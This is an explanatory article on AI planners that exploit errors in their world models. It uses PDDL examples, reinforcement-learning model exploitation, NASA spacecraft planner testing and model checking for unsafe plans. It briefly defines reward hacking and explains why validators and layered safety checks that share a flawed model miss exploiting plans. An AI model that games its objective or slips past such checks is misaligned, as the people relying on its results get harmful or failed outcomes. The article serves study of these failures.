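# Planners that exploit errors in their own world models

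## Planners, world models and how a search finds a model's errors

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal or earns a high score. It searches in a world model, which describes what each action does, before a person or machine carries out the plan. Some world models are lists of rules that engineers write by hand, and others are neural networks that learn from recorded experience to predict what happens next. Both kinds contain errors. Many of these do not affect a given plan, but some let the planner find a plan that works only in the model, because one of its steps relies on something that cannot happen in the real world.

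In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by collecting rewards, a planner's exploitation of errors in its world model is usually called model exploitation. Researchers in classical planning, an older field that relies mostly on hand-written models, tend to speak of incorrect models and incorrect plans. The mechanism is much the same in both fields, but it is easier to see in classical planning, where a whole world model fits on half a page.

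### Classical planning problems

A classical planning problem starts from a finite set of facts, such as "the truck is at the depot" or "package P is at site A". A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Actions turn one state into another. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, write each action as four sets of facts: those that must be true beforehand, those that must be false beforehand, those the action makes true (its add effects, eff⁺) and those it makes false (its delete effects, eff⁻). The first two sets are the action's preconditions. If a state s meets them, the action applies, and the next state is

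s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

which means: take the delete effects out of s, then put the add effects in.

The facts and actions together form the domain model. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact, where each action is applicable in the state left by the previous one. An optimal planner returns a plan with the fewest actions (or the lowest cost), while a satisficing planner returns any plan it finds.

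A planner is sound if everything it returns is a plan in this sense. The definition refers only to the model's facts and actions, so a sound planner's plans are guaranteed to work only if the model is right. The field has usually assumed that it is. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) lists the standard assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action is indivisible, with effects that are deterministic and fully predictable. The guarantee carries over to the world only if something like the condition in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) holds, namely that every plan made with the model can be executed in reality and passes through the same states there.

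### A truck in two places

Most planners read their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from a planning competition in 1998. In PDDL, the modeller writes a delete effect as a negated fact among the other effects, not in a separate list (*Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*). Here is a small domain with one truck that carries one package at a time, and a problem in which the truck stands at depot D and must fetch package P from site A.

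```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (truck-at ?from)
  :effect (and (truck-at ?to)
               (not (truck-at ?from))))

(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?place)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?place) (at ?p ?place) (empty))
  :effect (and (in-truck ?p)
               (not (at ?p ?place)) (not (empty))))

(:action unload
  :parameters (?p ?place)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?place) (in-truck ?p))
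  :effect (and (at ?p ?place) (empty)
               (not (in-truck ?p))))

(:init (truck-at D) (at P A) (empty))
(:goal (at P D))
```

The shortest plan has four steps: drive from D to A, load P, drive from A to D, unload P.

Now suppose the modeller forgets one line, `(not (truck-at ?from))`, in the effect of `drive`. The file is still legal PDDL. The specification makes every part of an action optional except its name, so no parser will object to a missing effect. But the truck now arrives at A without ever leaving D, and three steps are enough:

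| Step | State in the flawed model | State in the world |
|---|---|---|
| start | truck at D; P at A | truck at D; P at A |
| drive D to A | truck at D and at A; P at A | truck at A; P at A |
| load P at A | truck at D and at A; P in truck | truck at A; P in truck |
| unload P at D | P at D, goal reached | the action does not apply |

Execution fails at the third step because `unload` at D requires the truck to be at D, and the truck is at A with the package aboard. The model's error occurred two steps earlier, at the first `drive`, and the step in between ran without a problem.

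The good four-step plan still works in the flawed model, where each step applies and the plan ends with P at D. A satisficing planner might return it by luck. An optimal planner, which is better by the field's ordinary standard, is certain to fail here because it must return the shortest plan, and the flawed model allows one with three steps.

The gap between the two plan lengths grows with the number of packages. If k packages are at k different sites, the truck in the correct model has to bring each one back to D separately, which takes k trips out, k trips back, k loads and k unloads, or 4k steps. In the flawed model it never has to drive back, so the shortest plan has 3k steps. For a hundred packages, that is 400 steps against 300. The planner can order the drives and loads in many ways, so there are many 300-step plans. All of them fail in the correct model, because no plan shorter than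 400 steps works there, but they fail at different points. For example, a plan that starts by driving from D to the first site and then from D to the second fails at step two, because the truck is no longer at D.

### Why dropping a delete effect shortens plans

The truck is an instance of a general result that planning researchers use. In *The Metric-FF Planning System*, Hoffmann (2011) relaxes a planning task by ignoring the delete effects of all its actions. He works in STRIPS, the basic planning language, where preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true, never false. Under that restriction, any plan for the original task is also a plan for the relaxed one. Removing deletes can therefore add plans but not remove any, so the shortest plan either stays the same length or gets shorter.

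FF, the planner that Hoffmann's system extends, deliberately solves the relaxed task in each state it meets and uses the number of actions in the relaxed plan as an estimate of the distance to the goal. For the truck at the depot, the relaxed plan is the same false plan (drive to A, load, unload at D), so FF would estimate the distance as three when it is four. This error would do no harm, because the relaxed plan is only used to guide the search, and the plan that FF finally returns uses the actions with their delete effects in place.

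The relaxed task is also easier. Hoffmann notes that a program can decide in polynomial time whether the task has a solution, so when a planner's model has no delete effects, its false plans are quick to find as well as short. A model that is missing only one delete effect, like the truck's, may not be that easy to plan in.

### Permissive and restrictive errors

A permissive error lets the model allow, or reward, something that the world does not. A restrictive error rules out something that the world does allow. In a domain model where preconditions and goals only ask for facts to be true, the direction follows from the kind of slip:

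| Slip in writing an action | Direction |
|---|---|
| leaving out a precondition | permissive |
| leaving out a delete effect | permissive |
| adding an effect the action does not have | permissive |
| writing a needless precondition | restrictive |
| leaving out an add effect | restrictive |
| deleting a fact the action leaves alone | restrictive |

The table is no longer reliable when preconditions can require a fact to be false. For example, the depot might have a gate that locks only when the truck is not at D. In the flawed model the truck never leaves D, so no plan can lock the gate, and the same missing line is now a restrictive error.

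Aineto and Scala (2024) formalize the two directions in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. They compare models by their transitions, the triples of state, action and next state that a model contains. They call a model sound if all its transitions are also in the true model, and complete if it contains every transition of the true model. (Soundness of a model concerns how the model relates to the world, while soundness of a planner concerns how the search relates to the model.) A sound model is pessimistic, since its plans always work but it often misses others that would work too. A complete model is optimistic, since it contains every real plan but may also contain plans that fail. A planner's solutions are therefore trustworthy in a sound model, and its "no solution" is trustworthy in a complete one. The flawed truck model is neither sound nor complete. It keeps every real plan of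 the delivery problem, but its `drive` leads to a state with the truck in two places, which matches no transition of the true model.

Restrictive errors can also keep a planner from solving a problem. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) describes a method that learns a cautious model from observed runs. In the paper's small truck example, the learned move action requires the package to be at a certain location, although only the truck's location matters. With no observations, the learned model has no actions, so the planner can solve nothing. In the delivery problem above, if the precondition of `drive` included a needless `(empty)`, the truck could reach A and load but then couldn't move.

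The two directions of error differ most in how they affect a search. A restrictive error rules out plans that would work. If it rules out all of them, the planner reports that the problem has no solution, and the modeller, who knows that one exists, looks for the bug. Bercher and colleagues found that much of the work on repairing domain models starts from problems that should have a solution but have none under the model. If the error rules out only the best plans, the planner returns the next best, which works but is somewhat less efficient.

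A permissive error adds false plans, which often have a lower cost than the true ones because they skip the steps needed to meet a requirement the model has left out. The truck's missing delete effect saves a drive, and a missing precondition saves whatever actions would have made it true. An optimal planner picks the plan with the lowest cost, so it will return a false plan if even one has a lower cost than every true plan, however rare such plans are among the sequences the model allows.

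The two errors also have different effects when the truck follows the plan. A permissive error takes the truck to the place where the model is wrong, so a system that watches the outcome gets a chance to correct the error. A restrictive error keeps the truck away from that place, so it can remain uncorrected for as long as nobody tries what the model rules out.

### The same error with rewards and probabilities

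Reinforcement learning works with a different formal object, the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over initial states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. A policy π takes the place of the plan: it gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, with the reward at time t multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a policy is its expected return:

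J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Discounting limits how far ahead the calculation looks. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten when γ is 0.9.

Researchers call a transition model T that is learned from data a dynamics model. The probability of a trajectory includes one factor of T for every step, so an error in T affects every step where it applies, and later steps start from states that may never occur. Running a policy inside the model produces a rollout, which is a predicted trajectory with a predicted return, while the true return comes from running the policy in the world.

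Suppose a truck earns a reward of 10 when it delivers, with γ = 0.9. If it goes by road, it delivers at the fourth step (t = 3), for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. It could instead ford a river. If it gets across, it delivers at the second step (t = 1), for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it gets stuck, it earns nothing. The dynamics model gives the crossing a 95 per cent chance of success, but the real chance is 40 per cent.

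| Policy | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| take the road | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| cross the ford | 8.55 | 3.60 |

The planner picks the ford. It gets less than half of what the model predicted, and 3.69 less than the road would have brought. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the model gives 40 per cent and the truth is 95, the planner takes the road and misses the extra 1.26 it could have gained at the ford. It can't detect this error from experience, because it receives exactly the 7.29 that the model predicted. Even in the first case, the policy runs to the end and only earns less, whereas the truck's plan reached an action at its third step that turned out not to apply.

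A search can favour overestimates even if the model doesn't overestimate on average. Suppose there are ten routes, each truly worth 5, and the model's prediction for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal chance, so the expected error is zero. The planner takes the route with the highest prediction, which is 7 unless all ten predictions are too low, a 1 in 1,024 chance. With only one route to consider, the chance of an overestimate would be one half. Search pressure is how strongly a search selects for predicted success, measured here by the number of routes it compares. In this example, more search pressure makes the prediction less reliable, while the true return stays at 5.

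### Failure, harm and the wrong goal

The three-step delivery plan fails when someone tries to execute it, which is inconvenient and usually easy to notice. A plan can also complete every step, reach its goal and cause damage along the way.

Suppose that P is a drum of solvent, and that `load` should have required `(sealed ?p)`, with a separate action for sealing the drum at the site. The correct plan then has five steps. If the modeller left out the precondition, the planner returns the four-step plan, in which the truck drives, loads, drives back and unloads without the drum being sealed. The drum reaches D, as the goal requires, but solvent spills along the road. The model has no fact for spilt solvent, so checking the final state against the goal finds no error. Bercher and colleagues have cases like this in mind when they warn that, at the extreme, an incorrect model can create safety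 issues for the system and its surroundings.

Weld and Etzioni collected similar harms in 1994. In one of their scenarios, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves a steam roller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Their remedy is a constraint called `dont-disturb`, which overrides the goal. Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Suppose a constraint protects files that are not on tape, and the planner is considering deleting `paper.tex`. If the file is not on tape, the deletion violates the constraint, so the planner must either archive the file first or refuse to add the deletion. The result is much the same as if the delete command had a safety precondition.

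The check takes little computation, but it covers only the effects that the model lists. Weld and Etzioni assume that the list is complete. If the modeller never wrote down that loading an unsealed drum spills solvent, a constraint against spills won't stop the planner from loading one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) reviews comparable repairs for agents that follow policies. If the side effects are undesirable but not critical to safety, one can add a penalty for them to the agent's model and compute a new policy that avoids them as far as possible within a set limit on lost performance. For this repair too, someone must already have discovered the side effect.

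Finally, the goal can be wrong even when the model is right about every action. Suppose a manager wants the package at the depot but writes the goal as `(in-truck P)`, assuming a loaded truck will return there. The shortest plan is to drive to A and load the package. The plan works as the model predicted, but the truck stays at A. In reinforcement learning, scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want is called reward hacking.

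Reward hacking and model exploitation look alike because both give the planner a high score and a poor result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) distinguishes them by what is held fixed. Reward hacking involves two reward functions, the stated one and the intended one, in the same environment, while model exploitation involves two transition models under the same reward function. In either case, two policies swap rank between the two functions or models, as the ford and the road do above. A perfect world model would fix the three-step delivery, but the manager's truck would still stop at A. Stating the goal perfectly would help there, but the flawed model would still let the planner unload packages at a depot the truck had left.

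Harm from a missing safety precondition is harder to classify as an error in the model or in the goal. The files lost by the software agent could be blamed on the model, because the delete command lacked a precondition, or on the goal, because nobody specified that the files should survive. Weld and Etzioni assume that their agent has an exact model of what deletion does, which supports blaming the goal. The solvent case is more clearly a fault in the model, which did not include a spill at all.

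None of these cases requires the planner to want anything or to have any notion that its model is wrong. A breadth-first planner given the flawed `drive` tries every one-step sequence, then every two-step sequence, then starts on the three-step ones. When it reaches `drive`, `load`, `unload`, it checks each precondition against the current set of facts, finds `(at P D)` in the last set, and stops before trying any four-step sequences. With the missing line restored, the same planner finds no three-step plan, so it goes on to four-step sequences and finds one that sends the truck home before unloading.

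## Hand-written planning models, 1971 to 2022: testing, validation and verification

Planning models that list actions with their preconditions and effects go back to STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1977 the computer scientist John McCarthy described why such models always have gaps, which he called the qualification problem. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, summarizes it as the impossibility of stating, and reasoning with, every precondition under which an action has its intended effects. For example, a robot can push a box only if it is next to the box and has a clear path, the box is light enough and not bolted to the floor, and the floor is not slippery, and it is always possible to add more conditions.

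Engineers cannot list every condition that an action depends on. Each condition they leave out is a permissive error, but most of these errors do no harm because the omitted conditions usually hold. For example, most floors are dry and most boxes are loose.

Shakey's designers expected some plans to go wrong. Fritz describes their execution program, PLANEX, which stored with each step the facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to work from there. Before every move, PLANEX checked whether the goal already held. If not, it searched backward from the last step and ran the first step it found whose facts were all true. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed, or skip ahead if an outside event had made some steps unnecessary. If no step qualified, the robot had to make a new plan.

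This handles chance failures better than errors in the model. Suppose the model lists "the door is open" as an effect of pressing a button that does nothing. After the robot presses it, the door is still shut, but the conditions for pressing the button still hold. PLANEX therefore presses it again, and Fritz points out that errors of this kind can keep it in an endless loop. Replanning wouldn't necessarily help, because a planner with the same model would still treat pressing the button as a way to open the door.

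### Testing the Remote Agent planner

A spacecraft may not get a second attempt, so its engineers have to find errors before a plan runs. In two experiments in May 1999, the Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It included an on-board planner, a program that executed the plans and another that diagnosed faults. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes it as the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Nobody on the ground could intervene after the planner made a plan and before the spacecraft carried it out.

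The planner's domain model covered long firings of the ion engine, with breaks every few days to photograph asteroids for navigation and to communicate with Earth. Its rules required that if activity A was in the plan, activity B was too, at a specified time relative to A. Leaving out a rule has the same effect as leaving out a precondition, because the planner can then schedule A without B.

Smith and colleagues tested for two kinds of failure. The planner could run out of time without finding a plan, which they called a failure to converge, or it could return an incorrect plan, one that broke the requirements for commanding the spacecraft. Ideally they would have proved that the model entails the requirements, but they thought this was almost certainly undecidable in general, so they ran test cases instead. They used two test oracles, programs that decide whether a case has passed.

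The oracle for convergence only had to check how long planning took. The correctness oracle needed a specification to check the plans against. The domain model was itself a specification, but Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself". They wrote a small set of separate requirements in first-order logic, and spacecraft experts checked English translations of them. The oracle also translated the model's own rules into logic and checked the plans against them, to test whether the planning engine followed its model. Only the separate requirements could reveal that the model lacked a rule, and only if one of them covered the case. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the requirements might be incomplete and the translations wrong.

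The planner's inputs came to 20 parameters, including the start time, the direction the spacecraft faced, the state of the camera and the duration of its turns. Several had huge or infinite ranges, so a test engineer picked a few values for each, mostly by intuition. The team then built two sets of cases:

- In the all-pairs set, every combination of two values from different parameters occurs in at least one case. The number of cases grows in proportion to (v/2) log₂ k for k parameters with v values each, so doubling the number of parameters adds few cases.
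- In the all-values set, each case changes one parameter of a baseline that is known to work. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases.

The all-pairs set needs fewer cases for a large system, but each case differs from the baseline in several ways, which makes a failure hard to trace. Each case in the all-values set changes only one value, so that value is the likely cause of a failure. The sets had 126 and 119 cases, and another 22 tested the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues report a total of 289 and do not explain the difference.

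One round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took 3.0 of them, reviewing the results took 1.5, and running the cases and analysis programs took only 0.1. Developers released a new version of the software every six to eight weeks, often with changes to the model or the input files, and a test that ran on the wrong input without anyone noticing could pass or fail spuriously.

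Smith and colleagues sorted the defects by type and by the tests that had found them (the row and column totals on the right are sums of their figures):

| Type of defect | All-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Other tests and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
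| all | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

Any model errors the planner exploited are among the 51 defects that led to incorrect plans. Smith and colleagues don't describe these plans, so it is unclear how many of the defects were missing rules. Changing a single value was enough to expose 37 of the 51, which suggests that most did not depend on a rare combination of circumstances.

Some defects got past the formal tests. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues count 211 problem reports on the planner from the main period of testing in 1998, most of them from the formal tests, and 22 change requests from outside those tests in 1999. In nearly all of the 1999 requests, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time. The tests had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. A late change of schedule from six days to two had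 also removed the slack between activities. One problem arose only at certain combinations of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation window and the duration of the turn to the first asteroid. Tests that cover pairs of values can't reliably find such a problem.

Nayak and colleagues attribute the gap to a test generator that did not use the structure of the domain model. They used the model to work out 25 start times at which the plan's shape would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between those times. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of all possible start times.

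The Remote Agent took control on 17 May. The next morning it failed to shut off the ion engine on schedule, and the ground team stopped the experiment. The cause was in the code that executed plans, where two threads were each waiting for the other. This fault had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, and it did not involve the planner's domain model. A second, six-hour run that week met the experiment's remaining objectives. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults in flight, but add that they had no objective measure of its reliability.

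### Why a plan validator misses the error

Researchers who work with PDDL often check plans with VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. VAL reads the domain file, the problem file and a plan. For each action in the plan, it checks the preconditions and applies the effects, and then it checks that the final state satisfies the goal. VAL therefore detects an inapplicable action that a bug in the planner has put in the plan.

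A plan that exploits an error in the domain file passes VAL's check, because VAL and the planner use the same file. The three-step delivery with the truck in two places meets every precondition in the flawed file and ends with the package at the depot, so VAL would report a valid plan. Running a second planner, or proving the first one correct, wouldn't reveal the error either. Finding it requires information about the world that the model lacks.

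The *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2005) collected early work on this problem. Its organizers wrote in the preface that, in practice, most errors in planning systems are in the domain models. In one paper, Tania Bedrax-Weiss, Jeremy Frank, Michael Iatauro and Conor McGann of NASA's Ames Research Center look back on two checks for EUROPA, a NASA planning system. The first compared each plan with a stored plan that people had approved. It raised a false alarm whenever a harmless software change led to a different plan, and someone then had to approve the new plan by hand. The second compared the plan with the model's rules. Like VAL, it could show that the program had applied the rules wrongly, but not that the rules differed from what the modeller had intended.

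### A batch in the wrong pipe

The same four researchers give one of the few detailed accounts of a planner returning a plan that its modellers had not meant to allow. They were demonstrating PlanWorks, a program for inspecting plans, and Aver, a language for writing plan tests, using a model of a pipeline network that moves batches of petroleum products between tanks.

The network has three tanks, A1, A2 and A3. Pipe S12 connects A1 with A2, and pipe S13 connects A1 with A3. Each pipe holds exactly one batch and must always be full, so pushing a batch in at one end forces the previous batch out into the tank at the other end. Batch B12 starts in A3 and has to end up in A2. No pipe connects those two tanks, so B12 must go through S13 to A1 and then through S12.

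The researchers wrote their tests before they had seen a plan. The first test to fail required batch B12 to be in S13 at some time after it was in tank A3. PlanWorks showed that the plan moved B12 from A3 straight into S12, a pipe that doesn't touch A3. The rule for a batch in a tank required it to move next into a pipe, but didn't require that pipe to start or end at the tank. After the researchers added the missing constraint, the test passed.

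The false plan skips two pushes by sending B12 directly into S12. In the real network, B12 needs one push to enter S13 and a push from another batch to reach A1, then the same two pushes again for S12. The paper doesn't say whether the planner was looking for short plans, but the error could have occurred either way, because the planner had to pick some pipe for B12 and the model did not rule out the wrong one.

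The error was easy to correct, but finding it took a test based on the map of the network. Testing only the start and goal positions would not have revealed it. Bedrax-Weiss and her colleagues present the error as one they came across while building the example. However, the printed version of the faulty rule includes a comment identifying the missing constraint, so they must have edited the listing afterwards, and readers can't rule out that they prepared the whole error for the demonstration.

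If the account is accurate, this is a natural case, not one that researchers constructed to illustrate a method. The Remote Agent papers report hundreds of natural errors but print none of the bad plans, and most of the worked examples in the verification papers are constructed. A single plan from a tool demonstration can't establish how often planners in real use return similar plans.

### Safety checks on an Earth-observing satellite

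Another paper in the collection by Fox and colleagues describes how engineers tried to catch such errors on a working spacecraft. Benjamin Cichy, Steve Chien and others at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the software that began choosing observations on board NASA's EO-1 satellite in January 2004. A planner called CASPER schedules activities, a second program called SCL expands them into commands, and the satellite's older flight software executes or rejects them. CASPER and SCL have separate models of the satellite, and each layer can stop a mistake from the layer above.

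Specialists on each part of the satellite listed the ways the new software might cause damage. For example, an instrument could overheat if left on too long. CASPER therefore had to schedule a command to turn the instrument off within the time limit, SCL had a rule that turned it off if the limit passed, and the flight software would shut it down if both failed.

Layers of this kind protect against an error only if they don't share it. To keep the two models consistent, the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so any constraint missing from CASPER's model will also be missing from those checks. In the paper's example, the cover of the satellite's Hyperion instrument must be open for a calibration, according to the text and the code comments. But the CASPER code requires the cover's status to be "closed", and so does the generated SCL check. This may be a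 misprint, or the status variable may have a meaning the paper doesn't explain. Either way, the two layers agree, so comparing them would not reveal the discrepancy between the code and the description.

Two of the team's other checks did use outside information. The engineers had CASPER plan observations that the ground team had already commanded, and compared the two sequences of commands. If two commands came in a different order, the model might have been missing a constraint between them. The engineers also wrote a safety monitor without using any knowledge of the CASPER and SCL models. It checked the actual commands for violations of the safety rules from the reviews.

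Testing every combination of 36 parameters would have taken more than 68 billion runs even with two values each, so the team varied the parameters around a typical mission, as the Remote Agent's testers had. They simulated over six years of operations in six months. They do not report how many unsafe plans the monitor caught.

### Five criteria for a good model

McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, define what it means for a domain model to be good. They start from the requirements, which may be a formal document or may exist only in the heads of experts, and from an interpretation that maps each part of the model to something in the application. From these they derive five criteria:

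| Criterion | What it demands | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | at least one interpretation makes every statement in the model true | a loading action that requires a package to be at a place and also not to be there |
| accuracy | the interpretation given by the requirements makes every statement true | the pipeline rule that lets a batch enter a pipe away from its tank |
| completeness | the model's plans for a problem are exactly the acceptable solutions | the pipeline model again, because one of its plans can't work |
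| adequacy | the language can express what the requirements contain | basic PDDL, if the duration of actions matters |
| operationality | a given planner finds an acceptable plan within set limits of time and memory | the Remote Agent's model, when the search ran out of time |

McCluskey and colleagues call a model complete only if every plan in it is acceptable and every acceptable solution has a plan in it. An exploiting plan violates the first condition, and a restrictive error that rules out a good plan violates the second. Aineto and Scala's definition is less strict, because it requires a complete model to contain every real transition but allows false ones too.

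Consistency is the easiest criterion to check automatically, since a program can find a contradiction without any information about the application. This is also why the check misses many permissive errors. The pipeline model contained no contradiction, because it had no constraint that a batch can't pass from A3 into S12. To check accuracy, someone has to go through the possible actions and decide whether each could really be carried out when its preconditions hold, and whether it would then have the listed effects. If the requirements are informal, this is a matter of judgement.

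McCluskey and colleagues also note that a model can be complete without being accurate. It may describe an action incorrectly without that error ever affecting the solutions to the problems the planner has to solve. Because of the qualification problem, this is normal for a working model. A missing precondition does no harm until the planner is given a problem where it can exploit the omission, so a model that has passed tests on a hundred problems may fail on the next.

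PDDL gives the modeller little help here. McCluskey and colleagues criticize it for having few built-in constructs such as state invariants, which are rules every state must satisfy, for example that an object is in only one place at a time. Modellers usually know these rules but have to write them in another notation if they want a program to check them. Specialized tools for building and checking models exist, but at a 2016 competition in knowledge engineering for planning, most teams used only text editors, and some had not heard of the tools.

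Some flaws in a model can't show up in any plan. In *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, Vallati and Chrpa (2019) imagine an attacker who wants to slow a planner down without changing the set of plans it can return. The attacker might add objects that no plan needs, or an action that can never apply, such as dropping a ball that must be both held by a robot and lying in the room. The attacker might also add an action that removes a ball from the world. If the goal gives every ball a place, no plan can include this action, but the planner may waste time exploring what follows from it. The same flaws can arise by accident when people edit a model. VAL correctly accepts the resulting plans, so someone has to inspect the model itself to find the problem.

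### Searching a model for unsafe plans

Testing looks at a sample of plans, while a model checker is a program that tries to cover all of them. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes the simplest form, which begins with the initial states, applies every possible transition and repeats this for each new state, recording the states it has visited. If it reaches a state that violates a given requirement, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

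Pecheur reports that a model checker can explore millions of states in hours, far more than a set of test scenarios covers. But the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, so engineers usually have to check a simplified version. In his experience, most of the effort goes into translating the software into a form the model checker can handle. McCluskey and colleagues point out that planning adds another difficulty, because a model checker works from a fixed initial state while a domain model has to work for many initial states.

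Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that ordinary model checking also raises false alarms. A model checker reports any route to an unsafe state, even one that no planner would take because it doesn't lead to the goal. In their first example, starting a microwave oven with the door open leads to an error state, and a model checker reports this one-step sequence as a violation. But a planner whose goal is to heat food returns "close the door, start the oven", which is safe. Shrinah and Eder worry that engineers who try to remove the false alarm will restrict the model needlessly and perhaps introduce new errors.

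Shrinah and Eder take another example from a NASA study that used the model checker Spin. The planner had to schedule five activities that produced data, which went into a buffer that held four blocks. Two other activities emptied the buffer. Spin found a sequence that ran both emptying activities at the start, when there was nothing to empty. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer, so the fifth couldn't run. They object that this sequence isn't a plan, since the goal was to schedule all five.

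Their own method looks only for sequences that break the safety rule and also reach the goal. Let p be the condition that must hold throughout and g the goal, and let F mean "at some point in the sequence". They ask the model checker to verify

p′ = ¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g))

which says that no sequence both violates p at some point and reaches g at some point. Any counterexample does both. They also add the condition "the goal has not been reached" to every transition, so that the model stops as soon as g holds. Without this, the checker could reach the goal safely and do something dangerous afterwards, when a planner would already have stopped.

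To try the method, Shrinah and Eder adapted a cave-diving problem from the 2014 planning competition. A diver has to photograph an underwater location, L1, and return to the surface. The diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for every swim between neighbouring locations and one for taking the photograph. The safety rule forbids any state in which the diver is under water away from the entrance and neither the diver nor the location has a full tank. They ran four searches:

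| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| any violation of the rule | the diver swims to L1 with one tank and drowns |
| a violation, with only the photograph as the goal | the diver swims to L1 with two tanks, takes the photograph and drowns |
| a violation, with the full goal, but without stopping there | the diver completes the dive with four tanks, goes back in with the last one and drowns |
| a violation, with the full goal, stopping there | none |

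They concluded that this model is safe for this rule and this goal. The case is constructed and shows the method rejecting false alarms, not finding a dangerous plan.

The method would find some exploiting plans. Given the rule that a truck is never in two places, it would return the false delivery plan. But it searches within the model, so it can only detect violations that the model represents. Suppose the modeller had forgotten that taking the photograph uses up a tank. The planner would then send the diver out with two tanks, one for each swim. In the model, the diver would always have air when the rule required it, so even an exhaustive search with a correct safety rule would report no violation. In a real cave, the diver would use the second tank for the photograph and drown at L1, as in the second search.

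The method's guarantee also has a gap. Shrinah and Eder want to exclude redundant plans, which contain steps that the goal doesn't need, and they limit their claims to planners that never return them. Stopping at the goal removes unnecessary steps after it but not before it. If the microwave had a reset button that led from the error state back to the start, the checker could report "start the oven, reset, close the door, start the oven". This sequence passes through the error and reaches the goal, but its first two steps are redundant. Their proof shows that the violation comes before the goal but doesn't rule out such a detour. A satisficing planner might return this plan, so the report could be useful, but it isn't the kind of counterexample they define.

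### Using a planner to find flaws

Shrinah and Eder also ran their searches with the planner MIPS-XXL instead of Spin. They gave it the ordinary goal and required the plan to break the safety rule on the way. Any plan it returned would be an unsafe way to reach the goal, and if an exhaustive search found no such plan, the model allowed none. The planner is useful here because it can find unexpected routes through a model.

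Security testers use planners in a similar way. Vallati and Chrpa list penetration testing, the search for ways to break into a computer network, among the real applications of planning, and cite work by Jörg Hoffmann from 2015. Mark Boddy and colleagues had already applied classical planning to computer security in 2005. In such a model, a plan is a possible attack. The actions are steps an attacker could take, the preconditions describe the machines and weaknesses each step needs, and the goal is what the attacker wants.

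If the model leaves out a firewall, the planner may return an attack that the firewall would block. The testers can easily discover this mistake by trying the attack on the network. An error that makes the model too restrictive is worse for them, because the planner then misses an attack that would work and nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

### Planning around known gaps

If engineers know where their model is uncertain, the planner can take that into account. Robertson's Utah State University thesis, *Planning in Incomplete Domains* (2012), presents DeFAULT, a planner for models that mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Robertson had in mind systems that learn a task from a human teacher, who may easily leave out part of an action.

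His example is a component of a modular printer that jams either on every sheet of A4 paper or on none. The manufacturer's specification is too incomplete to determine which, so the model lists "the component is no longer clear" as a possible effect of feeding a sheet. Feeding one sheet works in both cases, but a plan that feeds a second sheet through the same component will fail if the effect is real, because the action requires the component to be clear.

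A pessimistic planner would treat the jam as certain and might find no plan, while an optimistic one would ignore it. DeFAULT assumes that the component stays clear but records the assumption this depends on. It passes these records from step to step to work out which combinations of assumptions would make the goal fail.

With n uncertain features, there are 2ⁿ possible true models, which Robertson calls interpretations. DeFAULT prefers plans that fail in fewer of them. For example, three uncertain features a, b and c give eight interpretations. A plan that fails whenever a is real fails in four of them, while a plan that fails only if b and c are both real fails in two. DeFAULT would prefer the second plan even if it took more steps.

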